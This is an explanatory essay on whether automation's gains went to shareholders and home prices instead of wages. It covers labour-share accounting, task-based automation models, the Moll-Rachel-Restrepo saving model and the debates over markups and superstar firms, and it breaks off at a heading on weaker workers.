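# Did the gains from automation go to asset prices and housing instead of wages?

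## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. In the United States it has fallen since about 1980. *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the official figure for businesses outside farming was about 53% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The labour share has also fallen in some other rich countries. Over the same decades, the prices of company shares and houses have risen much faster than pay. One account links these trends to automation, meaning machines or software taking over tasks that people did before. It holds that automation raised output, the owners of capital kept the gains, and those gains now appear as higher asset prices. *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026)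 gives the popular version, using the example of a car factory where robots now do most of the heavy lifting that scores of workers once did, so more of the money from each car goes to the shareholders who own the robots.

### The labour share and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* (2017) explains how American statisticians compute the labour share. They add employees' pay and benefits to an estimate for the self-employed, whom they assume earn as much per hour as employees, and divide the total by the value of output. The rest of the value of output is the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent.

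That remainder is much larger than what owners receive. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a piece for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, DiSalvo and York (2026) broke down each dollar of American gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Workers received 50.4 cents. Nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the wearing out of buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents went to taxes on production and on company profits. Owners received between 17 and 24 cents, depending on how one classifies the income of people who run their own businesses, which is partly pay for work and partly a return on investment. A new tariff also raises the "non-labour" share when it is calculated this way, although tariff revenue is not a return to capital.

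Economists distinguish a gross labour share, which measures pay as a share of all income, from a net one, which subtracts depreciation from that income first. The two can diverge. If firms replace long-lived buildings with software that they must renew every few years, the gross labour share falls, but owners may have nothing extra to spend.

Productivity is output per hour worked, with price changes taken out. It connects to pay through a line of arithmetic. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from the fact that the total wage bill equals the value of output times the labour share. Divide both sides by hours worked and the result is:

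average hourly pay = labour share × output per hour

This holds by definition, whatever causes either term to change. Suppose output per hour rises by 20% while the labour share falls from 65% to 60%. Pay then rises by about 10.8%, since 1.20 × 60/65 is about 1.108. Pay can therefore rise even when the labour share falls. In this example, the share would have to fall to about 54% before pay stopped growing.

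People can agree on these numbers and still disagree about who got the gains. If hours stay fixed and output rises from 100 to 120, workers' income rises from 65 to 72 and owners' income from 35 to 48. Workers are better off, and Axios includes this reply in its own story: a smaller share of a much larger total can still be a larger amount. But workers have 6 fewer units than the 78 they would have had at their old share, and owners got 13 of the 20 extra units. "The gains went to owners" is therefore true only if it means most of the gains rather than all of them.

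Pay can also fall outright. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that some automation displaces many workers while barely raising productivity, typically where wages were low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces. If the labour share falls from 65% to 60% but output per hour rises by only 3%, hourly pay drops by about 5%.

The identity describes average pay, and the labour share includes a chief executive's salary as well as a cleaner's, so a typical worker's pay can stagnate even if the share doesn't change. The identity also holds only when the same price index is used to adjust output and pay for inflation. Statisticians usually adjust output by the prices of what firms make and pay by the prices of what households buy, so when consumer prices rise faster, measured pay lags productivity even if the labour share is constant. Between 2000 and 2015, American productivity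 grew 1.1 percentage points a year faster than real hourly pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed 0.6 points of that gap to the falling labour share and 0.5 to the difference between the price indexes.

Computer manufacturing is the extreme case. Output per hour in the industry grew by 16% a year from 1987 to 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hourly pay fell by 3.4% a year measured against consumer prices, but rose by 14% a year measured against the prices of the industry's own products, because computers became so much cheaper. A large part of the productivity gain therefore went to computer buyers through lower prices, rather than to the industry's workers or owners.

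### How income becomes a price

Money that people describe as "flowing into" shares or housing goes to whoever sells them. When someone pays 500,000 dollars for an existing house, the seller receives the 500,000 dollars. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, buyers in a period of rising house prices took on larger mortgages to pay the higher prices, and the sellers undoubtedly spent some of what they received. After such sales, prices are higher for the houses sold and for similar houses that nobody has sold.

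A rise in the price of an asset that someone already owns is a capital gain. National accounts do not count capital gains as income because they add nothing to what the economy produced that year. Capital gains are therefore not part of the capital share, so a boom in house prices cannot by itself reduce the labour share, although higher rents can.

An asset's price depends on the income buyers expect from it and on the discount rate, which is the yearly return they require. If an asset will pay 10 a year forever and investors require 5%, they will pay 200 for it, because 10 is 5% of 200. The price could then rise to 250 because the yearly income has risen to 12.5 and investors still require 5%, or because the income is still 10 and investors now accept 4%. The price gain is 25% either way. In the first case the owner receives more income each year, which may have come from wages. In the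 second the owner's income is unchanged, and the next buyer gets a lower return.

Economists say a stream of income is capitalised when it is turned into a price in this way. This explains why gains in wealth can be much larger than the yearly loss in wages. In the earlier example, workers were 6 units a year short of their old share. If those 6 units became profit, and investors expected them to last and paid 15 times yearly profit for shares, share values would rise by 90, more than the entire wage bill of 72. Comparing a rise in wealth with a year's lost pay, as if the pay had turned into the wealth, confuses a stock with a flow.

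Some profit becomes assets directly, when a company keeps it and builds a plant. Profit can also raise asset prices through saving. Rich owners tend to save more of an extra dollar than workers do, and if they use those savings to bid for existing shares and land, buyers will accept a lower return. A shift of income towards owners would then raise prices partly by lowering the discount rate, so lower interest rates and the income shift are not always competing explanations.

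### Splitting a company's value

For shares, the argument about causes starts from a second identity:

company value = output × (profit ÷ output) × (value ÷ profit)

The middle term is the profit share, and the last is the valuation ratio, the price of an asset divided by its yearly income. A hypothetical corporate sector shows how the terms build on each other.

| | Output | Profit share | Valuation ratio | Value |
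|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10% | 15 | 150 |
| Output grows | 150 | 10% | 15 | 225 |
| Profit share rises too | 150 | 15% | 15 | 337.5 |
| Valuation ratio rises too | 150 | 15% | 20 | 450 |

Growth alone would have raised the value from 150 to 225. The higher profit share brings it to 337.5, and the higher price investors pay for each unit of profit brings it to 450, three times its starting value.

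Because the terms multiply, the share of the tripling attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the changes are applied. In the table's order, growth adds 75, and the profit share and the valuation ratio add 112.5 each. If the valuation ratio rises first, it adds only 50, after which growth adds 100 and the profit share 150. Economists avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. On that basis, growth and the profit share each account for 37% of the rise and the valuation ratio for 26%.

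Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2019), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, use the logarithmic form for American companies and concede that it is "clearly lacking causal interpretation". One reason is that the terms are not independent. Suppose companies must reinvest 6% of output to keep growing. When the profit share rises from 12% to 18%, profit rises by half, but the cash left for shareholders doubles from 6% of output to 12%. If share prices double too, the valuation ratio rises by a third although the discount rate has not moved, and a careless reader of the identity could attribute that rise to investors' enthusiasm when higher profits caused it. The opposite error is also possible, because if investors think a jump in profit is temporary, prices rise by less than profit and the ratio falls.

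A higher profit share does not have to come out of wages, because profit after tax also rises when governments cut company taxes, firms pay less interest, or foreign subsidiaries earn more. Greenwald and colleagues separate these effects by letting one factor change at a time.

The price of a house is likewise its yearly rent times a valuation ratio, with rent in place of profit. For owner-occupiers the rent is imputed, meaning that national accounts treat homeowners as paying rent to themselves. DiSalvo and York put imputed rent at about 3.6 percent of American gross income. When rents rise, imputed rent rises too and increases the capital share, even though homeowners receive no cash from it.

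### Four links and five views

For the gains from automation to have gone to asset prices instead of wages, four things have to be true.

1. Automation lowered the labour share. If it did, the share should have fallen most in the industries that automated most. Other causes could produce the same national decline, and part of the decline may be bookkeeping: Goldman Sachs economists, in the note that Lichtenberg describes, put about 40% of the American fall since the 1990s down to measurement. After the 1986 tax reform, for instance, many business owners began reporting as profit what they had previously reported as wages.
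2. The lost share became profit or rent. It could have gone to depreciation or taxes, in which case owners had little new income for anyone to capitalise.
3. Investors capitalised that income into asset prices. The rival explanation is that they accepted lower returns on much the same income.
4. The owners who gained were not the workers who lost. A machinist with a paid-off house and a pension fund full of shares is on both sides of the ledger. The concentration of share ownership makes such cases less important for shares than for houses, since the 5% of American households with the most stock hold 76% of its value. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve, described what follows when ownership is this uneven: people who hold assets that are rising in price tend to pull ahead of people who live mainly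 on their wages, and the gap compounds as the owners reinvest their returns.

The claim depends on a chain of steps whose effects multiply, so if each step is only half right, the whole claim is much less than half right. Greenwald and colleagues attribute 40% of the rise in American share values from 1989 to 2017 to income shifting towards shareholders, mostly from labour. If automation caused half of that shift, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would explain about a fifth of the rise in share prices. That would be a large effect for a single cause, but much smaller than in the popular story.

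The automation account is one of five competing views of the whole pattern. The market-power view is that firms raised their markups (the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit) or gained power over their workers, and would have taken a larger share of income with or without new machines. The land-scarcity view is that the gains went to the owners of well-placed land, as people with rising incomes bid against each other for a fixed number of locations. A fourth view is that asset prices rose mainly because interest rates fell, which raises the price of any lasting source of income, whoever receives it. The fifth, held by the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, is that American compensation has grown closely with productivity for fifty years when economists use consistent price indexes. If so, very little missing pay could have gone into asset prices.

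## The case that automation moved income from workers to owners

The automation view explains a falling labour share by technology alone. In the standard version, owners receive a larger share of income even though every market is competitive and firms gain no power over customers or workers. The task model explains why machines reduce the labour share, and a newer theory of saving explains why owners may keep the gain permanently instead of competing it away.

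### Tasks, displacement and new work

In older economic models, new machines made capital more productive, which raised the wages of every group of workers. Those models could not represent a robot taking over a welder's work. The task model can, because it splits production into tasks. For example, making a smartphone requires design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, marketing and transport (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, *Tasks at work*, 2025). Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. A worker's cost is the hourly wage divided by how much of the task the worker completes in an hour, and a machine's cost is its hourly rental cost divided by how much it completes in an hour. Machines cannot do some tasks at all.

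When a machine can do a task more cheaply than people, firms switch to it and workers lose that task. Economists call this the displacement effect. The switch also lowers production costs, so firms sell more and need more of every task, including those that people still do. This productivity effect pushes the demand for labour back up. New technology can also create tasks for people, such as programming or computer-assisted design. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement in their 2019 paper, and in their model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour.

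Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, and buyers always spend the same amount on each. Workers do 65 of them and machines do 35, so the labour share of income is 65%. A new machine then takes over five of the workers' tasks at 30% lower cost. The labour share falls to 60%, and total production costs fall by 1.8%. If firms can rent as many machines as they like at an unchanged price, workers are the only scarce input, and firms bid up wages by 3%, which uses up the saving. Output per hour rises by nearly 12% because there is more machinery for each hour of work, so wages grow only about a quarter as much as productivity.

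Much investment in machines takes no tasks away from workers, as when a firm replaces its old inventory software with a better version. In the task model, this kind of improvement always raises wages and barely changes the labour share. Heavy spending on computers is therefore weak evidence that automation moved income from workers to owners, unless the computers took over work that people had been doing.

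*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) shows how automation and the creation of new tasks can also keep pace with each other. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less attractive and new tasks for people more attractive. The labour share then stabilises, unless capital is so cheap relative to wages that machines end up doing everything. On the automation view, this balance has failed since about 1980 because machines took over tasks faster than new work appeared for people.

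### When pay falls along with the share

Average pay rose in the 100-task example, and it must also rise in the general model if markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, and firms can get unlimited capital at a constant cost. Some groups can still lose pay. Suppose 20 of the original 65 tasks belonged to factory workers who can do nothing else, and the machine takes over five of those 20. The factory workers' pay falls by 17% and everyone else's rises by 11%, so average pay rises by about 2%.

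Restrepo's review of the field, *Automation* (2023), gives two conditions that must both hold for such a loss. The displaced workers must find it hard to move into other work, and the cost savings must be small relative to the tasks lost. If the factory workers could switch jobs easily, they would compete with everyone else, the loss would spread thinly, and all wages would rise. If the machine were far cheaper than the workers, output growth would make up for the lost tasks.

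A falling labour share might even speed up pay growth. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, ask which labour share would maximise pay for a given amount of capital per hour worked. When the actual share is above that level, automating more tasks raises pay, because output grows proportionally more than labour's share of it shrinks. They estimate that the share was above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that its fall contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

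The estimate is fragile because it depends on the unit used to measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, the percentage rise in pay from a 1% fall in the labour share is the labour share times the logarithm of capital per hour, with one then subtracted. If capital is 150 dollars per hour, its logarithm is about 5, so with a labour share of 0.6 pay rises by 2%. If the same capital is written as 0.15 thousand dollars, the logarithm is about −1.9 and pay falls by about 2%. The result also assumes that technology caused the fall in the labour share. Autor and Kausik expect lower wages if firms with market power caused it.

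### The elasticity of substitution

Before the task model, arguments about capital and the labour share depended on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms shift from labour to capital when capital becomes cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative cost of capital leads firms to use about 5% more capital per worker. The extra quantity doesn't offset the lower price, so spending on capital falls relative to wages, and a labour share of 65% would rise to about 66%. If the elasticity is 1.5, the extra quantity outweighs the lower price, and the labour share would fall from 65% to about 64%. At an elasticity of exactly one, it would not change.

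Low estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are a problem for the view that cheaper machines reduced the labour share. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman attributed much of the worldwide fall in the labour share to cheaper capital goods, which in their model requires an elasticity above one. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, point out that studies of individual industries find less substitution than that. Autor and Kausik estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries taken together.

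The task model avoids the difficulty because automation changes what machines can do as well as what they cost. In the case most favourable to labour, every product needs all 100 tasks in fixed amounts. If each task costs one dollar and workers do 65 of them, labour's share of the cost is 65%. If a machine takes over five of those tasks at 70 cents each, labour's share falls to 60 dollars out of 98.50, or 61%. Even if the machine were free, labour's share would fall to 60 dollars out of 95, or 63%, before wages adjust. Restrepo shows that displacement lowers the labour share in firms and industries that automate, whatever the elasticity is.

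He is more cautious about the whole economy, because automation also raises the general level of wages and shifts business between industries, and either effect could push the national labour share back up. He expects both effects to be small.

In Ray and Mookherjee's model, the labour share falls even without new technology. Owners can accumulate machines without limit, but workers can add skills only to themselves and have limited working hours. As capital accumulates, wages rise relative to the price of machines, and it becomes worthwhile for firms to automate one task after another. The labour share then shrinks towards zero, even if it is very hard for firms in each sector to substitute capital for labour. This result requires that machines could in principle do every task, that robots can eventually build robots, and that buyers do not shift their spending towards things only people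 can make. Wages can still grow without limit, but more slowly than owners' income.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is far higher than standard estimates.

### Why owners could keep the gain

In the textbook model of saving, owners gain from automation only temporarily. A higher return on capital leads households to save more, and the new capital drives the return back to where it started. In the long run, all of the productivity gain goes to wages, as in the 100-task example. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) changes one assumption and gets a different result.

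In their model, households occasionally lose all their wealth. The loss stands for anything that breaks up a fortune, such as an heir who spends it, a death without a bequest or a failed investment. It strikes 4.5% of households a year, so a fortune lasts about 22 years on average. Each household that loses its wealth starts again with nothing but its wages. To keep people rebuilding, the economy has to offer a return high enough to reward them, and the more important capital is in production, the higher that return must be. Economists call this an upward-sloping supply of capital. In the long run the return satisfies:

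r − ρ = p × σ × α_net

Here r is the yearly return to wealth, and ρ (rho) is households' impatience, the yearly rate at which they mark down future consumption, allowing for the chance p of losing their wealth. The symbol σ (sigma) measures how much households dislike uneven spending over time. When it is high, they need a larger reward for putting spending off. The capital share net of depreciation is α_net.

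The formula comes from setting the wealth that savers add each year equal to the wealth that the losses destroy. If a household counts its future wages as an asset, its total wealth grows by (r − ρ)/σ a year. Call the economy's capital K and its yearly wages W. Future wages are then worth W/r today, and the balance is:

(r − ρ)/σ × (K + W/r) = p × K

Multiplying both sides by r puts owners' income, rK, on the right and all net income, rK + W, on the left. The ratio rK/(rK + W) is the net capital share, and rearranging gives the formula. With the values Moll and colleagues use, p = 4.5% and σ = 2, a ten-percentage-point increase in the net capital share raises the return by 0.9 percentage points. Automation increases the net capital share, so it permanently raises the return to wealth.

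A small rise in the return on capital can cancel workers' wage gains from automation. Under competition, a productivity gain must go to either higher wages or a higher rental cost of capital. In the 100-task example, the machine cut production costs by 1.8% and wages rose by 3%. If the rental cost of machines had risen by 4.6%, it would have absorbed the whole saving and wages would not have risen. If owners charge 11.5% of a machine's value per year, made up of a 6.5% return and 5% for depreciation, a 4.6% rise in that charge would raise their return to 7%.

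Moll and colleagues simulate the American case by letting automation raise the gross capital share from 34.5% to about 43% between 1980 and 2014. They assume machines do the automated tasks 30% more cheaply. Total factor productivity rises by only 2.5%, output rises by 11%, and the return to wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. Average wages are 3% lower in 2020 than they would have been without automation, and 1% lower in the long run. In the textbook version of the simulation, average wages end up higher than without automation.

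In the simulation, the ratio of capital to output grows by 15%, whereas it would have had to grow by 25% to produce the higher capital share if the return on capital had not changed. The ratio grows less because part of the extra income comes from a higher return on each machine. This also answers a common objection that if machines had replaced workers on this scale, the stock of machinery should have grown much faster than output.

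The higher return depends on assumptions about how readily people save and supply capital. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets (2026)*, the return can fall when automation makes capital abundant, even though output and the total wage bill rise. Low-skilled households with little wealth still consume less than they would without automation, because they own too little to benefit from the growth and their wages remain exposed. Workers can therefore lose even when owners don't earn more on each dollar of wealth.

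### Returns and top incomes

A permanently higher return also concentrates wealth, because households that go many years without a loss see their fortunes grow faster than before and pull further ahead of everyone else. In the model this produces a Pareto distribution, the pattern that top incomes and fortunes roughly follow in real data. Its inverse Pareto index runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more inequality within the top. The richest tenth of the top 1% receive about 35% of that group's income when the index is 0.54 and about 45% when it is 0.65.

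In the basic model, the index of top-end inequality equals the growth rate of surviving fortunes, (r − ρ)/σ, divided by p, the chance of losing one. By the formula above, this ratio is also the net capital share.

Capital income goes mostly to the rich, but in the model of Moll and colleagues, automation raises the income share of the top 1% mainly by making ownership more concentrated over time. They calculate that, with ownership as it was in 1980, a one-point rise in the net capital share would have added only 0.07 points to the top 1%'s share of income. That share rose from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012.

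The basic model produces an inequality index of only about 0.2, well below the American index of 0.54 in 1980. Moll and colleagues therefore add risk by letting 6.6% of households invest in businesses, whose returns vary, while the rest hold only safe bonds. Lucky investors then reach the top much faster, and the model can match the American index.

Separating businesses from bonds also helps reconcile the theory with falling interest rates. The American safe rate dropped by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020. Moll and colleagues reply that inequality depends on what rich investors earn on everything they own. These investors hold mostly businesses, and by estimates for 1980 they or their firms borrowed about 30 cents for every dollar of their own wealth, so cheaper borrowing raised their return. Yango's model offers a compatible explanation for how the two trends can coexist.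 In it, better AI raises returns, while longer lives lower them because people save more for retirement.

Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s. They also estimate the return gap, which is that return minus impatience and σ times the economy's growth rate. They subtract growth because a fortune must grow faster than the economy to pull ahead. The gap rose by 1.5 to 3.5 points. The difference between the two ranges, a point or more, reflects slower growth, which automation does not explain. The estimated return is owners' income divided by the cost of replacing business capital, so it includes profits from any source and differs from what someone earns by buying shares at market prices.

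In the extended simulation, automation raises the inverse Pareto index, a measure of income concentration at the top, from 0.54 to 0.65. Moll and colleagues say this is about 75% of the rise estimated by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, though they give roughly 70% elsewhere in the paper. Wages fall for everyone below the 80th percentile, by as much as 10% around the 25th, and rise by 7% at the 95th. Total income, including capital income, falls by 5 to 10% for households in the bottom half and rises by 55% for the top 0.1%.

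The model's results broadly resemble American data from 1980 to 2012, with two important differences. Wages contributed more to top incomes in the United States than in the model, which suggests that other forces also raised the pay of highly skilled people. Inequality also builds up far more slowly in the model than it did in reality. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that theories of this type produce inequality too slowly, and suggest that persistent differences in the returns people earn could speed up the process.

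### What the simulation assumes

The main weakness is how Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation. They set it to reproduce the entire fall in the American labour share between 1980 and 2014, then divided it among workers according to how much routine work each group did. The simulation therefore shows what automation would have done to wages and wealth if it had caused the whole decline, but it is not evidence that automation did so.

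Moll and colleagues recognise that other forces, including rising markups, contributed to the fall in the labour share. They argue that their results for the top would hold anyway, because higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on returns and the concentration of wealth if they raised owners' after-tax share of income by the same amount. This strengthens the theory of returns, but it also means that growing fortunes at the top are not evidence for automation over the other explanations. Those explanations differ in what they imply for investment and for the wages of particular groups. If automation caused only half of the fall in the labour share, it would account for roughly half of the simulated rise in inequality.

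Asset prices play almost no part in the model. Firms can always turn a unit of output into a unit of capital, so a machine never sells for more than it costs to make. Owners grow richer by earning and saving more. The model has no land, and the measured returns leave out housing and mortgages. Moll and colleagues list changing asset prices among the features they do not model.

A permanently higher return would, if anything, hold valuation ratios down, because investors who require 7.2% instead of 6.5% will pay about 10% less for the same lasting income. Automation could still raise share prices by increasing profits, but on these assumptions there is no reason for investors to pay more for each dollar of profit, or for house prices to rise faster than rents. Moll and colleagues mention that people with high incomes save a larger share of their income, which would work the other way by holding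 returns down and supporting higher prices.

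## The case that market power and weaker bargaining moved it

Economists who hold the market-power view argue that owners gained because companies with few competitors raised prices and companies whose workers had lost bargaining power held down pay. They give technology a secondary role, such as helping a few companies dominate their industries.

The markup of price over the cost of one more unit affects the labour share directly. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, write the labour share of a firm that pays the going wage as:

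labour share = output elasticity of labour ÷ markup

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour. If it is 0.65, a firm with a markup of 1 pays 65% of its income to workers, and a firm with a markup of 1.08 pays about 60%. Automation lowers the labour share by reducing the elasticity, while market power lowers it by raising the markup. Either could produce the same drop from 65% to 60% in the accounts, so economists need other evidence to identify the cause.

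### Pure profit

One approach is to divide the capital share into the cost of capital and pure profit. The cost of capital is what firms would pay each year to rent all their buildings, machines and software, and pure profit is the rest. If machines replaced workers, the cost of capital should have grown as a share of income, whereas pure profit's share should have grown if firms gained power over customers or workers.

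Firms own most of their capital, so nobody records a rent for it. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, estimates it from the required return on each type of capital. This is the yearly cost of raising money from lenders and shareholders, plus the rate at which the asset wears out, minus the expected rise in its price, adjusted for taxes. In his example, a firm has office space worth 880,000 dollars with a required return of 5%, and laptops worth 70,000 dollars with a required return of 41%. Its capital therefore costs 72,700 dollars a year. If the firm's income is 500,000 dollars and it pays its workers 360,000, the remaining 67,300 dollars, or about 13% of income, is pure profit.

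Barkai applied this method to American companies outside finance from 1984 to 2014. The labour share fell by 11% of its starting level. Capital costs fell even faster, from 32% of income to 25%. Interest rates had dropped, which reduced the required return on capital from 18.9% to 13.3%, and firms did not buy enough extra capital to make up for it. To keep capital costs at 32% of income, they would have had to increase their capital by about 42% relative to output, but Barkai's figures imply an increase of about 11%.

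Pure profit rose from −5.6% of income to 7.9%, an increase worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or $14,600 per employee. DeLong (2015), in *Discussion of Matthew Rognlie*, had similarly concluded from another economist's figures that, outside housing, markups and pure profits explained most of the movement in income shares and capital accumulation explained little.

These results seem to contradict the simulation by Moll and colleagues, in which automation raises the return on capital. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of the return. The return that Moll and colleagues measure includes the income that Barkai calls pure profit, while Barkai uses interest rates to infer the return that investors required.

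He also has evidence that doesn't depend on measuring capital. The labour share fell most in industries where the largest firms gained the most sales, and the relationship is strong enough to account for most of the overall decline. But this is a correlation, which a technology that favours large firms could also produce.

### What the leftover income is

Pure profit is what remains after subtracting the other items, so it includes any error in measuring them. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, give the remainder a neutral name, "factorless income", and test three explanations for it in the American private sector since 1960.

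The remainder was larger in the 1960s and 1970s than it has been recently, so if it is pure profit, firms must have had more market power then. It also moves closely with interest rates, because when rates fall, the estimated cost of capital falls and the remainder grows. Barkai's series starts in 1984, when rates were high and the remainder was unusually small, so it shows the rise without the earlier fall. Reading the remainder as market power requires explaining why that power would follow interest rates so closely. Cheap borrowing might help firms buy their rivals, for example.

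The remainder could also be a return on capital that statisticians do not count, such as brands and ways of organising work. Karabarbounis and Neiman find this plausible for recent decades, but before 1970 the missing capital would have had to make up nearly 60% of all capital. Barkai is more sceptical even about the recent period, because none of the many assumptions he tried about missing capital explained the whole rise in pure profit. Those that explained most of it required the missing capital in 2014 to be worth far more than all measured capital.

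Karabarbounis and Neiman prefer a third explanation, that firms' true cost of capital did not follow the interest rate on government bonds. Investors demand a risk premium, an extra return for holding something less safe than a government bond. If that premium rose as safe rates fell, capital stayed expensive and there was little pure profit. The cost of capital that would reduce the remainder to zero has been fairly stable for half a century, at between about 5% and a little over 10%. Karabarbounis and Neiman admit that they cannot explain why the gap between this rate and the government bond rate changed as it did. Barkai assumes that shareholders always required 5 points more than the yield on ten-year government bonds. He cites several studies in which the premium was constant or falling, and if it fell, he underestimated the rise in profit.

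Investors will pay more for a company than its buildings and machines cost if they expect it to earn lasting pure profit, but they have no reason to if the extra income only compensates them for risk. Stansbury and Summers (2020) point out in the Brookings Institution's *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* that American companies' market value has risen relative to the cost of replacing their assets since the early 1980s. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which a machine never sells for more than it costs to make. Missing capital could also explain the rise, because buyers of shares would be paying for assets that the statistics leave out.

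### Markups

Estimates of markups avoid the cost of capital, at least at first. Company accounts don't report the cost of making one more unit, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, infer it from spending on inputs that a firm can adjust within a year:

markup = output elasticity of the inputs ÷ their cost as a share of sales

Suppose a firm spends 70 cents per dollar of sales on such inputs, and its elasticity is 0.85. To produce 1% more, it needs about 1.18% more inputs, which cost 0.82% of its current sales. The extra output sells for 1% of current sales, so the price is about 1.21 times the cost of the extra output. If the firm spent only 53 cents per dollar of sales on them at the same elasticity, the markup would be about 1.6.

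De Loecker and colleagues found almost exactly this change among publicly traded American companies. The average markup, with each company weighted by its sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, while the median did not change. The average rose because the highest markups grew, with the 90th percentile going from 1.5 to 2.5, and because sales shifted towards companies with high markups.

The markup estimate depends heavily on which costs count as adjustable. De Loecker and colleagues use the "cost of goods sold", which covers materials and the labour that goes directly into production. It leaves out selling and administrative costs, such as advertising, head-office salaries and much research, which have taken up a growing share of company spending over the decades. When James Traina counted both categories, the average markup rose only from 1.15 to 1.17 between 1950 and 2016, compared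 with a rise from 1.19 to 1.45 using the cost of goods sold alone. Karabarbounis and Neiman also find an essentially flat markup when they include both.

A high markup is not the same as high profit, because it may only cover overheads. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, give the link between them:

1 − profit as a share of sales = (average cost ÷ cost of one more unit) ÷ markup

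If average cost equalled the cost of one more unit, a markup of 1.61 would leave 38% of sales as profit. De Loecker and colleagues calculate a profit rate of only about 8% in 2016, after overheads and capital costs. Most of the markup therefore covered costs that do not rise with each extra unit.

De Loecker and colleagues reply to the overhead objection that profit still rose, from about 1% of sales in 1980. Overheads grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, and markups grew by more than enough to cover them. But their measure of profit also depends on the assumed cost of capital. They set that cost at the Federal Reserve's short-term interest rate plus a fixed 12% for depreciation and risk, so falling interest rates raise their measure of profit, as they do Barkai's.

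A further objection is that economists can mistake automation for market power. If a machine takes over some of the workers' tasks, the output elasticity of labour falls, and an economist who misses that change will overestimate the markup. In the earlier example, if the labour share drops from 65% to 60% and the economist still assumes an elasticity of 0.65, the estimated markup is 1.08. Fernald and colleagues collect evidence of this problem. Using the same factory data for 1970 to 2010, Devesh Raval found that American markups rose by about 90% when he calculated them from labour and fell by about 50% when he used materials, although the two should in principle agree. Mert Demirer found that the markup in American manufacturing rose from 1.30 to 1.50 between 1961 and 2018 under a standard method, but only from 1.25 to 1.30 when he allowed technology to make labour more productive relative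 to other inputs.

The dispute was still open in 2026. In 2025, Lanier Benkard and co-authors reported that the code behind the 1.61 figure drops 27% of the observations for lacking overhead data that the main calculation does not use. The dropped companies tend to have lower markups, and leaving them out exaggerates the upward trend. De Loecker and Eeckhout defended their selection, and Benkard's group replied. A 2026 update using industry data from 1949 to 2016 found that markups remained modest. Fernald and colleagues conclude that the evidence for rising markups is "far from settled". The evidence that a small group of listed companies charges far more than its production costs is stronger than the evidence that market power rose across the American economy.

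### Superstar firms

The national labour share can fall even if it doesn't fall at any company. Suppose one firm pays 70% of its income to workers and a more efficient rival pays 50%. If the rival's share of their combined income grows from a quarter to a half, the combined labour share drops from 65% to 60%.

Autor and colleagues looked for this pattern in the American Economic Census, a survey of nearly all businesses in the sectors it covers, from 1982 to 2012. They studied 676 industries in six sectors with about 80% of employment. Sales became more concentrated in the largest firms in most industries, and the labour share fell most where concentration rose most. The fall came largely from business moving to firms with low labour shares, while the average firm's share changed much less. They found similar patterns in other rich countries. They call the firms that gained "superstar firms".

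Weaker competition could explain all this, if dominant firms kept rivals out and regulators let them merge. But stronger competition could explain it too, because customers who can easily compare prices move to the most efficient producer, which grows even as every firm has to cut its markup. Technology is another possible explanation, since Walmart could spread the cost of its computerised supply chain over far more sales than a small chain could.

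Autor and colleagues doubt that weak enforcement of competition law is the main cause. Concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators have been tougher on large firms, and productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. De Loecker and colleagues agree that sales moved to firms with low labour shares, but say that market power caused both the growth of those firms and their low labour shares. In related work, they trace the rise in market power to technology and changes in market structure.

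A superstar firm may have a low labour share because it charges high markups or because it uses more machines and software per worker. Large firms may also automate more, since they can spread the cost over more sales. The shift in sales towards superstar firms is therefore compatible with the automation account. According to *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025), research by Harrison using millions of firm records found that technological change contributed most to the fall in the labour share and market power contributed less.

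Rising concentration of national sales also does not necessarily mean that customers have fewer choices, because a national chain can enter a town and add a competitor. Stansbury and Summers see little evidence of a large rise in local concentration in services, or in manufacturing after counting imports. AI may change this. Reuters (2026) reported in November that Federal Reserve Governor Barr thought either competition could make AI cheap and spread its gains widely, or a few winning companies and their investors could take most of them.

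### Weaker workers

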